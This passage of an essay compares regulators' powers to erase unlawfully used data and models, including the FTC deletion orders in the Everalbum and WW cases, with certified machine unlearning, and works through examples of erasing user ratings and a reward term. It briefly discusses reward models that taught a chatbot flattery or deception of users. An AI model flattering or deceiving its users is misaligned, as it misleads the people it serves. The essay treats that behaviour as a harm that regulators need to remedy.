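When a European regulator finds that a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data, it can do more than enforce individual requests. According to the EDPB, the regulator can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem instead.

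The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has issued such orders several times. In 2019 it ordered the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to delete information it had gathered through a Facebook app. The order also covered "any algorithms or equations" that originated "in whole or in part" from that information, as quoted in Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

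The next case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos for face recognition without proper consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* reproduces part of his statement, in which he called the forfeiture a correction of earlier decisions that had let companies keep such technology.

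In 2022 the FTC obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They had marketed a weight-management service to children as young as eight and illegally collected the children's data, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the companies paid $1.5 million and had 90 days to destroy any model developed even partly with that data.

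Everalbum and WW each had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the models. Neither had to pass a technical test of removal. Everalbum also had to file a compliance report after a year and create certain records for ten years. On request, it had to produce records and let the FTC interview its staff. This is similar to the access an embedded assessor would want, except that the company can't withdraw it.

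Companies may also delete models without a published order to do so. In March 2026 the dating site OkCupid settled with the FTC over giving about 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in 2014. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It also told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on the data. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Because it had received the photos twelve years earlier, it may already have had most of the benefit.

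The phrase "in whole or in part" makes these orders stricter than any certificate, because compliance depends on how the company made the model. Suppose Everalbum had kept its face-recognition model and removed the photos' influence with ε = 0.01. On a plain reading, the result would still be a model developed partly with the photos, because the company started from weights that they had shaped. Bounding the difference between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models would not change that. The company could comply by retraining without the photos, even if the weights came out identical to the unlearned model's, or by returning to a checkpoint saved before it first used the photos.

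### Laxer or stricter than a certificate

The French guidance offers some support for a less strict reading of the law. It lets a company refuse a request if retraining is too expensive, or filter the model's outputs without changing its weights. Certification has no exception for cost. A developer can claim the guarantee only by adding all the noise the proof requires, even if that much noise stops the model from working.

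The strict reading relies on the wording of Article 17, which requires erasure rather than a reduction in influence. A certificate allows some probability of failure, δ. With δ = 0.00001, a million separate removals could leave about ten people's data entirely in place without invalidating any certificate.

Both readings are right about different stages of a request. A person either has a right to erasure or doesn't, and a small ε doesn't change that. What the company must then do to a model depends, at least in the CNIL's guidance, on what is proportionate. The law and the certificate measure different things, so they shouldn't be placed on a single scale of strictness.

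| Standard | What it examines | Is an output filter enough? | Is a certificate with ε = 1 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity, EDPB | Whether anyone could obtain training data about a person | Not if people can extract the data directly | It is evidence, but only about the records removed |
| Erasure from a model, CNIL | Whether the response to the request is proportionate | Yes, if it is robust and retraining is disproportionate | The guidance doesn't say |
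| Everalbum order, FTC | Whether the data played any part in making the model | No | No |
| Certified removal | Whether the model's distribution is close to that of a retrained one | No | Yes, if the developer chose ε = 1 as the target |

In every row, the company has to provide the evidence, which may be documents, attack tests, a sworn statement or a proof. Graßhoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify approximate unlearning, so a regulator that wanted to accept a certificate would have to set its own limit on ε.

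### A user's ratings

Suppose a company used a user's 40 thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers to train a reward model, and the user now wants the ratings erased. Ratings linked to an account are personal data because they relate to an identifiable person. The user also needs one of the grounds in Article 17 of the GDPR, such as withdrawn consent. If one applies, the company has to delete the 40 ratings from its dataset.

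The user's claim against the models is much weaker. The GDPR would apply to the policy only if somebody could reasonably get personal data out of it, and it is hard to imagine a prompt that would reveal who clicked thumbs-down on a particular answer. The claim would be stronger if a model were trained on the text of the conversations, because it could memorise personal details. For the ratings alone, the company could probably delete the records, leave them out of the next reward model, and keep the present policy.

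If the company wanted a certificate anyway, it could get one with little loss of accuracy. In the linear reward model from the earlier worked example, with 100,000 comparisons and each rating counted as one comparison, removing the 40 ratings one at a time leaves a total gradient of at most 4. Certification at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 then needs noise with σ ≈ 18, which gives a typical error in a score difference of at most about 0.018. With β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the odds between two answers by a factor of about 1.2, while a preference learned from a thousand comparisons changes them by a factor of 81.

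The company could respect the user's rights in full and still make the model slightly worse for everyone else, because success would not depend on how the model behaves afterwards. Suppose flattering answers had won 20,000 comparisons and lost 10,000, and the user's 40 ratings were among the losses. Removing those ratings raises the reward for flattery from 0.693 to 0.697, which at β = 0.1 increases the odds of a flattering answer by about 4%.

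### A reward term

Suppose a safety body asks the company to remove the influence of a whole reward term, such as the one OpenAI used for the Nerdy style. Article 17 gives the right to erasure to the person the data is about, and a written standard for a grader isn't about any person. If the reward came from human comparisons, each annotator might have a right to have their own choices erased, but the safety body would have no such right.

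A privacy regulator could do more, but only indirectly. It can order erasure without a complaint if a company has processed personal data unlawfully. If the company had unlawfully processed the ratings behind a reward for flattery, an order to erase the model would remove the flattery too. But the regulator could issue the same order if the ratings had made the model more honest, and could not issue it against a harmful reward built from lawfully processed data. The EDPB notes that authorities under the EU's AI Act have separate powers. A demand based on how a model behaves would need to rely on powers like those or on the company's agreement.

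The reward term's forget set is also much larger than the user's. It includes everything derived from the training runs that used the term, whereas the user's consists of 40 records. If the company released the weights, other developers may have built on them too. Graßhoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark", because companies in the supply chain usually know only their immediate neighbours. The GDPR requires a company that erases personal data to notify those it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but it imposes no matching duty to report a faulty reward.

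The safety body needs a change in behaviour, which it would have to check with behavioural and relearning tests. A finding that the model is anonymous wouldn't help, because an anonymous model can still flatter its users. A filter might be enough for a verbal tic such as mentioning goblins, but flattery is harder to filter because it has no fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's Codex instruction worked much like a filter, but it would not have met the CNIL's standard of robustness because OpenAI published a command for switching it off.

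The deletion orders are a more useful template for the safety body. The body could ask the company to list every model developed "in whole or in part" using the reward, or using answers from a model trained with it, and to swear that the list is complete. This requires good records, but nobody has to estimate how much of the reward's influence remains in the weights. The company could then go back to the last model not on the list.

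The company would lose everything useful the listed models had learned, as happened with the GPT-4o rollback. Chopra defended such losses as taking away the fruits of deception, but that reason doesn't apply to a developer who rewarded playfulness and accidentally taught a model to mention goblins. An order like Everalbum's would be far out of proportion to a verbal tic. It would be easier to justify for a reward that had taught a model to deceive its users, particularly if the developer knew and kept using it.
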